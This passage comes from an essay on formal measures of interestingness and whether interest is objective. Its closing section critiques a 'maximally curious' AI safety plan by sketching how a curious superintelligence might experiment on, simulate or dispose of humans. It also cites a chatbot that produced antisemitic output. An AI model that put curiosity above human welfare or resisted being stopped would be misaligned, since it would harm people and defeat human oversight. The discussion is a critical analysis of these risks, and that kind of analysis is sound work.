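The obvious fix is to count the pattern in a string and leave out the noise. Sophistication, which Moshe Koppel introduced in the 1980s, does this by dividing a description of the string into two parts. The first part describes a set of strings, and the second picks out one member of that set. Only the length of the first part counts. If a string has half a million coin flips followed by half a million zeros, the set could be "all million-bit strings whose second half is zeros". This set takes few bits to describe, and the coin flips go into the second part.

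More exactly, the sophistication of a string *x* is the smallest Kolmogorov complexity of any set *S* in which *x* is a typical member. "Typical" means that there is no shortcut for picking *x* out of *S*, or in symbols

K(x | S) > log₂|S| − c

where K(x | S) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when given *S*, |S| is the number of strings in the set, and *c* is a small allowance.

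The coin flips are typical of the set of all million-bit strings, which is very easy to describe, so their sophistication is close to zero. The string of zeros forms a set of one that is also easy to describe, so its sophistication is low too. Unfortunately, the same is true of the digits of pi, whose sophistication can't be much more than the 1,000 bits of the program that prints them. Sophistication therefore keeps noise from getting the highest score, but it still gives pi a very low one.

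It is hard to say what would get a high score. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) shows that a random process with a simple description is very unlikely to produce a string that lacks a simple model. Highly sophisticated strings provably exist, and *Meaningful Information* describes some in which almost none of the information is accidental. But Kolmogorov doubted that such objects occur in nature, and a theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that no one can prove that a particular string is one of them. According to Finzi and colleagues, the limit on what can be proved is often only a few thousand bits.

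The physicist Charles Bennett instead measured how long the shortest program that produces a string takes to run, which he called the string's logical depth. In his talk *Computation and Civilization*, Bennett (2013) justifies this measure by Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation. The shortest program is the most plausible account of how the string arose, so its running time is a plausible estimate of the work that went into making the string.

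Logical depth puts our three strings in the right order. A program can print the zeros as fast as the computer can write. A program for the coin flips has to contain them in full, but it can print them just as fast. A short program for pi has to calculate each digit, which takes longer. *Correspondence and Independence of Numerical Evaluations of Algorithmic Information Measures* (2012) uses pi to show that a string can be easy to compress and still take work to decompress. Pi isn't especially deep, though, because an ordinary computer with a good method can calculate a million binary digits in less than a second. A better example of a deep string, from *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008), is one that describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

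*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (2011) describes a "slow growth law", by which a deterministic program is very unlikely to turn a shallow string into a deep one quickly. A deep string is therefore good evidence of a long history.

A string's logical depth can change greatly with a small change in the program length allowed. If the shortest program for a string takes a century to run and a program one bit longer takes a second, it would be odd to say that the string took a century of work. Bennett's fuller definitions therefore consider nearly shortest programs too, which requires choosing how many extra bits to allow. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) prove that there is an infinite series of strings whose depth, for suitably chosen allowances, grows faster than any computable function, but whose growth becomes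 computable with one more bit of allowance.

Even a stable measure of depth would not measure interestingness. A computer could spend a century on a calculation that nobody cares about, and its output would be very deep. Pi is also as deep for a mathematician who has known its formula for forty years as for a student about to discover it, though the student may find it more interesting.

### The noisy television

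A measure can distinguish the student from the mathematician only if it takes into account what the observer already knows. The simplest way to do this is to have the observer guess each digit before seeing it, and count the mistakes. By this measure, something is interesting if the observer predicts it badly.

In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, recalls that his first curious programs worked this way, earning reward in proportion to their errors. He had optimistically assumed that a program would learn wherever it made many mistakes. A year later he pointed out the flaw. An observer predicting the zeros soon stops making mistakes, but one predicting the coin flips will be wrong about half a million times and never improve. A program that seeks out errors will therefore keep watching a television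 showing static. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, and the blogger Scott Alexander has worried that a curious machine might prefer noise to people for much the same reason.

Information gain avoids the problem by measuring how much the observer's beliefs change. Suppose an observer thinks a box is equally likely to print only zeros or to flip a fair coin for each digit. If the first ten digits are all zeros, the probability that the box prints only zeros rises from 50% to about 99.9%, an information gain of 0.99 bits. The next 999,990 zeros add almost nothing. If the box is flipping a coin, the observer knows this after the first 1 and learns nothing more about how the box works from later digits, however unpredictable they are. Schmidhuber reports that in 2005 Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi used this measure to predict some patterns in where people look, and that it did better than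 certain earlier methods.

But an observer can only gain information about possibilities it has considered. If the box prints the digits of pi, the observer in this example will conclude that the box is flipping a coin and lose interest. Simple counts of which digits follow which won't correct the mistake, because they don't help the observer guess the next digit. The observer needs to think of a program that produces the digits.

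### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's own proposal is compression progress, the amount by which an observer shortens its description of its data as it discovers a pattern. He calls data beautiful to an observer if the observer can describe it briefly, and interesting while that description is getting shorter. In symbols,

I ∼ ∂B/∂t

where *B* is the beauty of the data to that observer, *t* is time, and *I* is interestingness. A familiar and simple thing can therefore be beautiful and boring.

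Imagine a student who knows about repetition but has never thought of looking for pi. Using the program lengths from before, her progress is as follows:

| String | Bits needed at first | Bits needed after study | Bits saved | Bits saved on returning later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Pi | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0 |

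Of the measures so far, this one comes closest to how people react. Pi becomes interesting while she is discovering the pattern and stops being interesting once she knows it. The zeros score nothing only because she already understands repetition. An observer unfamiliar with repetition would save almost a million bits on them, which may be why a baby can enjoy dropping the same spoon many times.

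The measure could also explain why researchers have been unable to locate the peak of the inverted U. Schmidhuber denies that there is an ideal ratio of the expected to the unexpected. In his view, a listener should choose a song unfamiliar enough to contain a new pattern but familiar enough for the listener to find it, so the right song depends on what the listener already knows. He thinks this is why Schoenberg's twelve-tone music appeals mainly to people who have studied its rules. If he is right, the peak should differ between people and change over time for the same person.

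Schmidhuber claims that this principle explains science, music and jokes, among other things. In 2008 his evidence was mostly anecdotal. For example, he described catching himself in a mirror with an idiotic grin each time he got better at juggling three balls. He also suggested an experiment in which people would learn to predict sequences and report when they felt most rewarded, to test whether they felt this when their predictions were improving fastest. His principle doesn't easily explain why parents are still absorbed by a baby's hundredth smile, since they have surely stopped learning much from it.

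Another problem is that the number of bits saved depends on how much data there is. If the student had two million digits of pi, the same discovery would save her 1,999,000 bits, and its score would double. Schmidhuber's favourite example is Newton's law of gravity, which makes the description of every falling apple much shorter. By this measure, the law's score rises whenever somebody records another fall. We could divide by the length of the data, but then a tiny pattern in a tiny string could score as highly as gravity, and we can't choose between the two measures from the formula alone.

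Compression progress also comes too late to guide attention. Until the student thinks of pi, she has made no progress on either its digits or the coin flips. If she spent time only on what had already rewarded her, she would drop both.

### Forecasting the next discovery

In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) try to solve this problem by defining interestingness as a forecast of future compression progress. They base this definition on the observation that people often call something interesting because they feel it has more to reveal. They want self-improving systems to be able to choose what to study before using computing time on it.

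They begin with a graph that shows, for each number of computing steps *r*, the length of the shortest program that can produce the string within *r* steps. The graph for the zeros is low from the start, and the graph for the coin flips stays near a million however many steps are allowed. The graph for pi starts near a million, because with very little time a program can only copy the digits out. It drops to about 1,000 once there is enough time to calculate them. Each drop is a possible discovery, and the forecast is about whether there are more drops to come.

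An observer always brings prior knowledge to a new string, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber join the new object to a compressed record of everything the observer has already learned, and draw the graph for the two together. The object may be noise, or it may contain a pattern of its own, but the most interesting case is when the object and the record explain each other. For example, our naturalist might learn little from a list of finches' beaks alone, but she could describe the list and her notes on which island each bird came from much more briefly together than separately. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore call interestingness "a relational property between the object's structure and the subject's current internal state".

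Their main theorem is about how long an observer has gone without a discovery. They measure effort on an unusual scale based on the Busy Beaver function, BB(*k*), which is the longest time that any program of *k* bits can run before it stops. An observer that has reached *t* on this scale has searched through BB(*t*) steps. If its last discovery came at *m*, then the probability of another is roughly

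2^−(t−m)

so each further step of one on the scale halves the chance. The number and size of earlier discoveries hardly matter. This differs from the practice of many researchers who build curious programs, who usually look at how large the latest improvement was.

To work out these probabilities, they have to assume something about which strings the world is likely to contain. They compare three assumptions, or priors, which they explain with a monkey at a keyboard. The numbers below are for a case where the observer's best description is 1,000 bits longer than the point it has reached on the effort scale:

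| Prior | What the monkey types | Chance of another discovery | Average saving if one comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The string itself | Low | 2 bits |
| Algorithmic | A program that prints the string | About 1,000 times higher | About 500 bits |
| Speed | A time limit, then a program | Almost none | About 500 bits |

Expected progress, which combines the chance and the saving, is about 250,000 times as great under the algorithmic prior as under the length prior. So two observers with identical records can have very different reasons to continue if one thinks programs produced the world and the other thinks its contents are mostly accidental.

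The theorem is weaker in practice than the formula suggests, because its exponent contains an error term that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. For a million bits that logarithm is about 20, so the probability could be wrong by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million, or possibly much more. The theorem is therefore informative only after a very long period without a discovery. The Busy Beaver function also grows faster than any computable function, so most of the running times in the proofs are physically impossible.

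Herrmann and Schmidhuber knew this, so they also ran tests with realistic running times. In three very simple computing systems, they ran every program up to a certain length for at most 100,000 steps. This came to about 120 million programs in the first system, 34 million in the second and 2.3 billion in the third. When several programs printed the same output, they could draw its graph and compare the remaining progress with the time since the last drop. In all three systems, outputs with a recent drop had more progress to come on average, especially under the algorithmic prior. The results under the speed prior were less pessimistic than in the theory.

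These tests are good evidence that the pattern isn't just a product of impossible running times, but the outputs of tiny programs have little in common with symphonies or ecosystems. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suspect that the weather and living things are different, because each discovery about them uncovers more puzzles. For such things, a long history of discoveries may be a better sign that more will follow than a recent discovery is. They also accept that no forecast will work for some strings, such as pi. Its only drop comes after a period with no progress, so an observer who followed the rule would be most inclined to give up just before finding the pattern. She would have a good reason to continue if she learned that the string came from a mathematics department. Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat that kind of knowledge as a change of prior.

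### What a limited observer can see

Computing power affects what an observer can learn as much as knowledge does. Finzi and colleagues define a measure for observers with limited time, which they call epiplexity. It applies to a source of data. Among all the programs that can assign probabilities to the data within the time allowed, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program, and its value for the chosen program is the epiplexity. The second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the observer has the program, and it measures whatever still looks random.

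A cipher shows why the time limit matters. A short program can stretch a secret key into a million digits that look random. Their Kolmogorov complexity is low because the program and the key are short, and to anyone who has the key, the digits are a simple pattern. But Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer who lacks the key and has only a realistic amount of time, such a source has almost no learnable structure and nearly maximal randomness. The proof assumes that secure ciphers are possible, which most cryptographers believe.

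A limited observer can also have more to learn than an unlimited one. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid live or die according to a few simple rules, and shapes called gliders emerge and travel across the grid. An observer with unlimited time could apply the rules to every cell and would need to know nothing else. An observer who can't do this has to learn what gliders are, how they move and what happens when they collide. This would help explain why a world with simple laws can occupy scientists for centuries.

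Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data and measuring how much its predictions improve during training. By this method, photographs of animals score higher than the same photographs with their pixels shuffled. Like sophistication, though, epiplexity is low for pi, because a short program can generate all its digits. They caution that epiplexity measures how much structure an observer extracts, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task.

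### Choosing the observer

Once we have specified the observer, interestingness in the sense of compression progress can be a matter of fact, and so objective in the weak sense. Whether the student saves 999,000 bits doesn't depend on how excited she is. If she were thrilled by the coin flips because she thought she had found a code in them, she would be wrong.

Strong objectivity would require the mathematics to determine the observer too. The student saves 999,000 bits by finding the pattern in the digits of pi. The mathematician already knows the digits and a dog will never find the pattern, so neither saves any. No equation gives the student's result priority over the other two. Averaging the results would require deciding which observers to include and how much each counts. If an object counted as interesting whenever any possible observer could make progress on it, the zeros would be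 as interesting as pi, because some possible observer has never encountered repetition.

An ideal observer with unlimited computing power would find every pattern at once and make no further progress, so nothing would interest it for longer than an instant, though it might seem a less arbitrary standard. Herrmann and Schmidhuber use the Busy Beaver scale partly because it makes their results independent of any particular computer. They favor this independence because it is hard to justify treating one computer as the most basic. But they achieve it only at running times that no real observer could reach, and at realistic running times, what counts as a discovery still depends on the computer.

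The result also depends on how someone encodes the object as bits. A recording of the position of every atom in the naturalist's study would consist almost entirely of data about heat and dust, so her theory of species would barely shorten it. The same theory would make her notebooks much shorter, even though they describe the same room. The diversity index has the same weakness, because it also depends on the choice of description.

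### Whether a high score is good

Unusually, Bennett has openly asked whether one of these measures could serve as an ethical standard. In his 2013 talk he wanted a test, not centred on human beings, of what civilisation should preserve, and he considered logical depth. A good deed would be to make something hard to replace, which "increases the complexity of the universe". He liked that this gives value to books, species, cultures and complicated thoughts, and makes it especially bad to destroy the last copy of any of them.

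He also raised two objections. The first was that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good. He replied that we should average over the consequences, since the bomb destroyed a great deal of complexity in Hiroshima. The second was that a thousand copies of a book are hardly more valuable than one, but a thousand happy people shouldn't be valued the same way. He replied that people's experiences overlap very little.

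That answer works for the varied world but not for the repeated one, where the experiences overlap completely. A program that can produce one naturalist needs only a short extra instruction to produce the other 999, and copying takes little work compared with producing the original life. Judged by logical depth, the repeated world would therefore be only slightly better than a single life, while the varied world might be far better than both. This result agrees with a preference for variety but gives it no new support, because Bennett recommends depth on the grounds that it gives high scores to things people already value, and he adjusts the theory when it gives a high score to a bomb.

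The adjustment for Hiroshima also gives a strange account of what was wrong with the bombing. It counts the loss of private thoughts and friendships as a loss of complexity, but leaves out the pain of people who survived with burns, which was no doubt complex. Compression progress has the same gap. A new plague with an intricate way of evading the immune system could give virologists years of discoveries. These would count as real compression progress, but the calculation doesn't measure whether the plague is good or bad.

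## Whether interestingness can be objective

Mathematicians can measure how much an observer learns from something, but someone must first choose the observer. That leaves open whether there is a right choice, and whether a thing can be interesting independently of any observer.

Around 300 BC, Euclid proved that there are infinitely many primes, the whole numbers above 1 that have no divisors except 1 and themselves. If you multiply together the primes on any finite list and add 1, dividing the result by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. The primes that do divide it are therefore missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime. For example, 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 is 30,031, whose prime factors are 59 and 509.

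Hardly anyone would rather read a thousand phone numbers from a town they will never visit than a mathematical proof. But people can agree that the proof is more interesting without agreeing on what makes it so. Interestingness could be a property the proof has independently of all minds, or a relation between the proof and what somebody knows. Calling the proof interesting could also mean that it merits interest, regardless of who feels any, or that every capable mind would come to find it interesting.

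### A property independent of all minds

If the proof is interesting in the way a stone has mass, it would be interesting even if nobody had ever lived. The interesting-world claim, in its pure form, requires objectivity in this strong sense.

It is hard to find a property that could do this job. Euclid's proof is short and covers infinitely many cases, while the phone list covers a thousand, but a proof can have both of these features and still be dull. Every multiple of 38 is also a multiple of 19, and every multiple of 39 is also a multiple of 13. A computer could print millions of truths like these, each with infinitely many cases and a shorter proof than Euclid's, and they would soon be as dull as the phone numbers. We could add conditions until only the good proofs met them all, but we would be choosing the conditions by checking which proofs people find interesting.

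The idea is also puzzling in itself, because an interesting thing deserves or rewards attention, and nothing can reward attention where there is none. A defender could say that the proof deserves attention even in an empty universe, because any visitor would have a reason to study it. But that depends on the visitor, since one with the mind of a spider would have no such reason.

People do sometimes defend the pure form. *Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?*, a discussion on LessWrong, asks whether machines that had killed everyone might still build something cool. One commenter wondered why anyone would care if no humans were left to be interested, and recalled people on the forum who thought interesting things were worth having even if nothing sentient ever noticed them. The reply was that "interesting" meant only valuable by human standards in some respect, as a civilisation of happy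 machines would be. But happiness is a different value from interestingness, and it needs somebody to feel it.

### A relation to what somebody knows

Chocolate is poisonous to dogs but not to people. Whether it is poisonous depends on the animal, but the answer for dogs is not a matter of opinion. Interestingness may work the same way. Euclid's proof is interesting to a student who can follow it and hasn't seen it before, but not to a toddler. The phone list is slightly interesting to someone until they notice that numbers from the same district begin with the same digits.

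This account makes interestingness objective in the weak sense, and it underlies compression progress and most other formal measures that take the observer into account. It explains why people disagree so much about what is interesting, and it still allows that some of them are wrong, such as a man who spends years looking for a hidden message in the phone list.

A mathematician who has spent forty years teaching Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a harder case. She learns nothing from it now but still calls it interesting, and she seems to be right. Perhaps she means that it is interesting to her students. Or perhaps she could still learn more from it. A small change to the argument shows that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, and she may expect to find other variations.

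The relational account has more trouble with trivial knowledge. Suppose a shop assistant learns a clever numbering system for 40,000 types of screw. The system is full of patterns that were new to him, and it makes his notes much shorter. If interestingness is measured by how much he learned, the system could be more interesting to him than Euclid's proof. Some people will accept this, but others will think that the proof is about something more worth knowing, and that no measure of how much he learned can capture the difference.

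### Questions worth asking

The philosopher Stephen Grimm tries to explain this difference in *What Is Interesting?* (2011), which shares its title with Silvia's paper. He starts with William Alston and Alvin Goldman's point that if truth were all that mattered in inquiry, memorising phone books would be worthwhile. They therefore said that what matters is truth on topics of interest or importance to us. Grimm replies that a topic can be *of interest* to someone without being *interesting*. The 323rd number in the directory for Wichita, Kansas, is of great interest to anyone who wants to ring that person, so Alston and Goldman's restriction doesn't exclude the phone book.

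We also can't tell which topics are interesting by whether people are curious about them. Someone who can't remember who sang a familiar song may stop what they're doing to find out, even though the question isn't interesting. Conversely, Grimm suspects that many people who bought Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* gave up after a few pages because they doubted they could follow it, not because they thought the origin of the universe was dull.

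Grimm proposes that interesting topics get their interest from a few basic questions, including "What is there?", "How does it work?" and "How did it get to be that way?" He thinks people who ask the first question want to know what *kinds* of things there are. The number of grains of sand in some patch of the Sahara doesn't answer it, because a random patch of desert isn't a kind of thing. Physicists looking for new types of particle are asking the question in the right way. Grimm thinks this also explains why fireflies are fascinating, since animals don't usually light up and fireflies blur a boundary that people expect to find in nature.

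His fourth question is "How should I live?" He uses it to defend celebrity gossip, because the rich and famous have what most people want, and their divorces and breakdowns are evidence about whether money and fame make anyone happy. He also uses it to explain the other three questions, since people want to live well and can't achieve that without knowing how the world works. When he asks why people find the question of how to live interesting, he answers that they just do.

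Euclid's proof does well by this test because it shows how primes and multiplication depend on each other. The phone list does badly, although a directory from 1930 might help a historian explain how a town developed. The screw system falls in between, which seems right.

Grimm raises several objections to his own theory. His son is fascinated by solar eclipses, which nobody can control and which have little to do with how well the boy's life will go. Perhaps a practical interest in how things work has spread beyond its original use, much as a habit of saving useful objects can turn into stamp collecting. Or understanding the world may itself be part of the best kind of life. Grimm has no good answer to another objection, that where his next meal will come from matters a great deal to his well-being but isn't an interesting question. Importance for living well therefore can't be enough to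 make a topic interesting.

Grimm also concedes that interest depends a good deal on the person, including what they expect and whether a question is still open for them. In a world where almost every animal glowed, people would ignore fireflies and marvel at the ordinary housefly. The question of whether God exists would stop being interesting to someone who died and met God, and it holds little interest for an atheist who is certain of the answer. Grimm tentatively proposes that questions can be objectively interesting, while things and events are interesting only to particular people. On this view, someone with no interest in how to live is missing something that everyone ought to see, but someone bored by fireflies isn't. He admits that the Big Bang doesn't fit neatly, because it is an event, yet a person bored by it also seems to be missing something.

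Grimm makes a good case that human judgements about what is interesting are not arbitrary. He gives less support to strong objectivity, because his explanation ends with a fact about people. This matters for a mind like Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser, which already knows how to "live" because its only goal is to have more paperclips. Grimm concedes that a question no longer interests someone for whom it is closed, so the most interesting question of all, how to live, would not interest this machine. It would care how the world works only as far as the answer affected paperclips.

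### What merits interest

On this account, something is interesting if it merits the feeling of interest, whether or not anyone actually feels it. A burning house merits fear even from a man asleep upstairs who feels none. Similarly, Euclid's proof may merit interest from a student who is bored by it, and the phone list may not merit the interest of the man searching it for a hidden message.

David Hume defended a similar view of beauty in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He thought beauty was a matter of feeling, but that some people's feelings were better guides than others'. He illustrated this with a story adapted from *Don Quixote*, in which two men taste a wine and one detects a hint of leather while the other detects iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume took the standard of taste to be the shared verdict of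 judges who have good sense and delicate perception, have practised, have compared many works, and have freed themselves from prejudice.

Good judges of interestingness would presumably choose the proof. The yawning student lacks practice, and a person enthralled by phone numbers may have little to compare them with. But Hume didn't expect his judges to agree about everything. He thought a man might prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. Agreement among judges may also not last. Hume thought that ranking John Bunyan as high as Joseph Addison was like calling a molehill as high as Tenerife, and today far more people read Bunyan. Either Hume was not a good judge of Bunyan, or the standard has changed. Hume also relied on a common human nature to make his judges agree, so their agreement could reveal what merits interest from people but not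 from every possible mind.

Something must merit interest because of what it is like, not because of some reward for attending to it. Grimm mentions in a footnote a maniac who threatens to kill you unless you get the numbers in a phone book right. You would then have an excellent reason to attend to the numbers, but they wouldn't be any more interesting. Philosophers have found it hard to make this distinction in general, because learning something from a proof also looks like a reward for attending to it.

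In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom relies on the idea of merit when he distinguishes feeling interested from being in an objectively interesting condition. People in his solved world could easily feel interested, because they could delete their capacity for boredom. But he points out that they would then lose attitudes that fit their objects. Someone who could never be bored would find the phone list as fascinating as Euclid's proof.

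Part of this loss is practical and could be fixed with a timer, since such a person might never put the list down. The rest is a loss only if it matters whether attitudes fit their objects. Grief suggests that it does. Most of us would not want to take a pill that made us feel delighted at a friend's funeral, even though it would spare us pain, because grief is the right response to losing a friend. Boredom with a list of phone numbers is far less important, but it is the right response too. People in a solved world could also make boredom painless without deleting it, so that they still noticed when something was not worth their time.

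Far more things merit interest than anyone has time for, so people can't be obliged to take an interest in all of them. Someone who never studies mathematics isn't making a mistake, though it is perhaps a mistake to spend a lifetime on phone numbers. Something can also merit interest without being worth having, like the prison that fascinated the historian.

### Whether every capable mind would agree

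If different kinds of minds converged on what they found interesting, interestingness would have a standard that isn't merely human. Any mind that can count could discover Euclid's theorem, and any that needed secure ciphers might have a use for large primes, but no alien would come up with the phone list. If all sufficiently capable minds came to care about proofs, discoveries and new experiences, human interest in them would look much less like an accident of evolution.

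The best argument for convergence is that any agent, meaning anything that acts to achieve goals, needs to explore. An agent that settles on the first method it finds will do badly, so it has to balance using what it knows against looking for something better. This might suggest that every successful agent must sometimes get bored.

Yudkowsky anticipated this argument in *In Praise of Boredom*, where the paperclip maximiser explores only as a means to making more paperclips. At first it would put a lot of resources into finding better ways to harvest stars and make paperclips. As the expected gains from further searching fell, it would spend less time thinking and more time making paperclips.

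A simple calculation shows when such a machine should stop doing research. Suppose it has 10,000 days left, and it can spend each day on research or on making paperclips. The first day of research raises its daily output by 10%, the second by 1%, the third by 0.1%, and so on. A day of research is worth it only if the extra output over the remaining days exceeds one day's production. The third day gains about ten days' worth of paperclips. The fourth would gain slightly less than one day's worth, so the machine should do research for three days and make paperclips for the other 9,997. If it had ten billion days left, a million times as many, it should do research for only six more days, or nine in total.

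Yudkowsky's critics reply that boredom is useful to almost any agent with a goal, because agents often fail by getting stuck in a repetitive routine. They argue that a machine would develop boredom as a means to its other goals, so nobody would need to build it in as a basic value. One critic adds that fruit flies and coast guards search in similar patterns, with many short moves and an occasional long one, because these patterns are mathematically efficient. On this view, human boredom is a rough version of the best search procedure, and a more intelligent machine would have a better version.

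The calculation depends heavily on how quickly research stops increasing output, which gives the critics some support. Suppose instead that each day of research raises daily output by the same amount, equal to what the machine could make in a day at the start. Its best plan is then to do research for about 5,000 of its 10,000 days. It would look extremely curious for half its existence, but it would still stop and then repeat one method until the end.

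One critic says that a machine that mines gold would get bored of unprofitable scientific research but not of digging holes. That kind of boredom removes what humans find interesting and keeps what they find dull. Another critic points out that mathematicians have proved that no general method can solve certain types of problem, so a machine that needed the answers could keep discovering new mathematics forever. This is possible, but the machine would only have a reason to work on an unsolved problem if the answer would help with its goal, and most answers would make no difference to how many paperclips a machine could make.

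The critics therefore show that curiosity is likely to be common among capable minds while they still have useful things to learn. Yudkowsky shows that this kind of curiosity ends once it is no longer useful. Capable minds could all explore as a means to other goals without valuing what is interesting for its own sake.

Minds might also disagree about what counts as repetition. Yudkowsky imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys its games because each one is different. It then reads its own code and sees that it runs the same routine to evaluate every position. Both descriptions are accurate, and no fact about the games determines which one the program should care about. He thinks people should look for novelty at a middle level, and not get bored with very basic things like breathing or very general ones like learning from evidence. That is sensible for humans, but aliens might choose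 another level. If a slightly different shade of pixel were enough to make a video game feel new to them, they could play the same level forever. Aliens with a stricter standard than ours might look at one day in one human life, see no reason to look at another, and find the varied world almost as repetitive as the repeated one.

Even humans may not agree on what is interesting. One reader of *In Praise of Boredom* asked whether it describes human boredom or only Yudkowsky's, since plenty of people can enjoy playing *Mario Kart* thousands of times. Another reply was that most people's lives change more than they seem to, and that these people would find a truly static world unbearable. Both could be right if people need some novelty but disagree about how much is enough.

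Even if different minds failed to converge on valuing interestingness, it could still have objective value, because some minds might be unable to recognize it. The most helpful evidence would be a mind with a quite different history that valued variety for its own sake. Nobody has met such a mind, and the argument from exploration is no reason to expect one.

### Elon Musk's curious machine

Elon Musk has proposed relying on something like convergence for human survival. When he launched his company xAI in July 2023, he said the safest AI would be "maximally curious" and seek the truth. *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* (Shin, 2023) quotes his reason, that to a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity." He thought all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system together were probably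 less interesting than people. He also preferred curiosity to programmed morality because someone would have to decide whose morality to program.

Musk gave a fuller argument in February 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether humans were really the most interesting possible arrangement of atoms, and why a machine wouldn't prefer robots. Musk answered that eliminating humanity would free enough resources for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, all of them identical. He said the machine would also lose the chance to see how humanity develops. He wanted intelligence to grow in "scope" as well as "scale", meaning more types of mind as well as more minds. This is close to preferring the varied world to the repeated one, with a machine making the choice. He told Patel that these were only probabilities, and that he didn't expect humans to stay in control of anything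 much more intelligent than they were.

Musk gave a similar account to the biographer Walter Isaacson in an interview broadcast on 20 October 2026. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an edited Chinese translation, he said a curious system would regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution. He compared people's future to that of chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom humans mostly leave alone. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that he also joked, "I hope AI is nice to us."

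Scott Alexander had answered the original plan within days, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well as a result. Being interested in something is different from caring about it. A curious machine might find human suffering as informative as human happiness, or give half of humanity good lives and make the other half suffer as a control group. Musk's nature reserve example partly answers this objection, because some things about chimpanzees are only visible when nobody interferes with them, and the same is probably true of people. But humans keep chimpanzees in laboratories as well as in reserves, and many of the people who protect the reserves do so because they care about the animals.

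Alexander also argues that curiosity ends once it is satisfied. Scientists have sometimes raised colonies of contented rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to experiments such as measuring how long a rat will struggle before it drowns. In Musk's defence, human history is less repetitive than life in a rat colony, and a civilisation that keeps inventing things may keep surprising its observer. But the machine would then have a reason to keep people surprising, and it could do that by starting a war.

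Alexander also objects that a machine might learn more efficiently from simulations. It could dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles and then run simplified copies, much as *SimCity* represents citizens as little more than preferences about traffic. Someone defending Musk could reply that there may be no shortcut to predicting a civilisation, so a simplified copy would miss whatever was worth seeing. But a detailed simulation could still be more convenient than the original, because the machine could pause it, change one event and run it again. Once the machine had scanned everybody, the physical people would no longer be its only source of information.

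Finally, Alexander doubts that a curious machine would be curious about the same things as we are. A formal measure might give a high score to something we find dull. In his example, the most complex thing about humans turns out to be how their fingerprints form, so the machine might grow a trillion fingers in vats and take no interest in anyone's cooking. Compression progress avoids the noisy TV problem but doesn't rule this out. So even if humanity is interesting, it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would find it interesting. If interestingness depends on what an observer already knows, a mind that knows far more than we do could be bored by us without being mistaken. Even if humanity merits interest, a machine could fail to feel any, just as a student can be bored by Euclid.

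In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that humans would have to be more interesting than everything else the machine could make with the same resources, not just more interesting than rocks. If the machine's goal is variety, it could build robots that differ from one another.

Musk's best answer is that sparing humanity would take very little of a machine's resources. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that ran the solar system could leave the whole planet alone and lose almost no energy. Humans would only have to be interesting enough to justify that small loss, even if other things were more interesting. The argument works well if the alternative is another copy of a robot the machine has already built billions of times, but badly if the machine keeps thinking of more interesting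 uses for the Earth, since humanity's safety would then depend on the machine running out of those ideas before it ran out of other planets to use.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares raise a related objection about truth in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all would be lethal, because "happy, healthy, free humans" are an inefficient means of producing truths. The same matter and energy could run telescopes, particle accelerators and computers. A few people might be worth studying, but truth-seeking gives no reason to keep billions of them, or to keep them happy. The desire to understand something can even be a reason to destroy it. Alexander imagines a machine that empties the solar system so that it can know the position of every atom there.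 Mowshowitz makes the same point about Musk's wish to know where humanity will go, since the easiest answer to find would be "nowhere".

A separate problem is that nobody knows how to give a machine exactly the desires they intend. Yudkowsky and Soares cite xAI's chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after its developers told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. They argue that training a machine to behave in a truth-seeking way doesn't reliably make it care about truth. Alexander notes that this problem is no worse for Musk than for anyone else. But he thinks a machine that follows orders has an advantage over a curious one, because somebody can tell it to stop if it starts doing something terrible in the name of curiosity.

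Musk's position is more reasonable if curiosity is one of several values. Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for a machine and objects only to making it the whole plan. A machine that was kind as well as curious would have a reason to want human lives to go well, and its curiosity might stop it from choosing the same pleasant life for everybody. But people's safety would depend mostly on the machine's kindness, and Musk would again have to decide whose idea of kindness to use.

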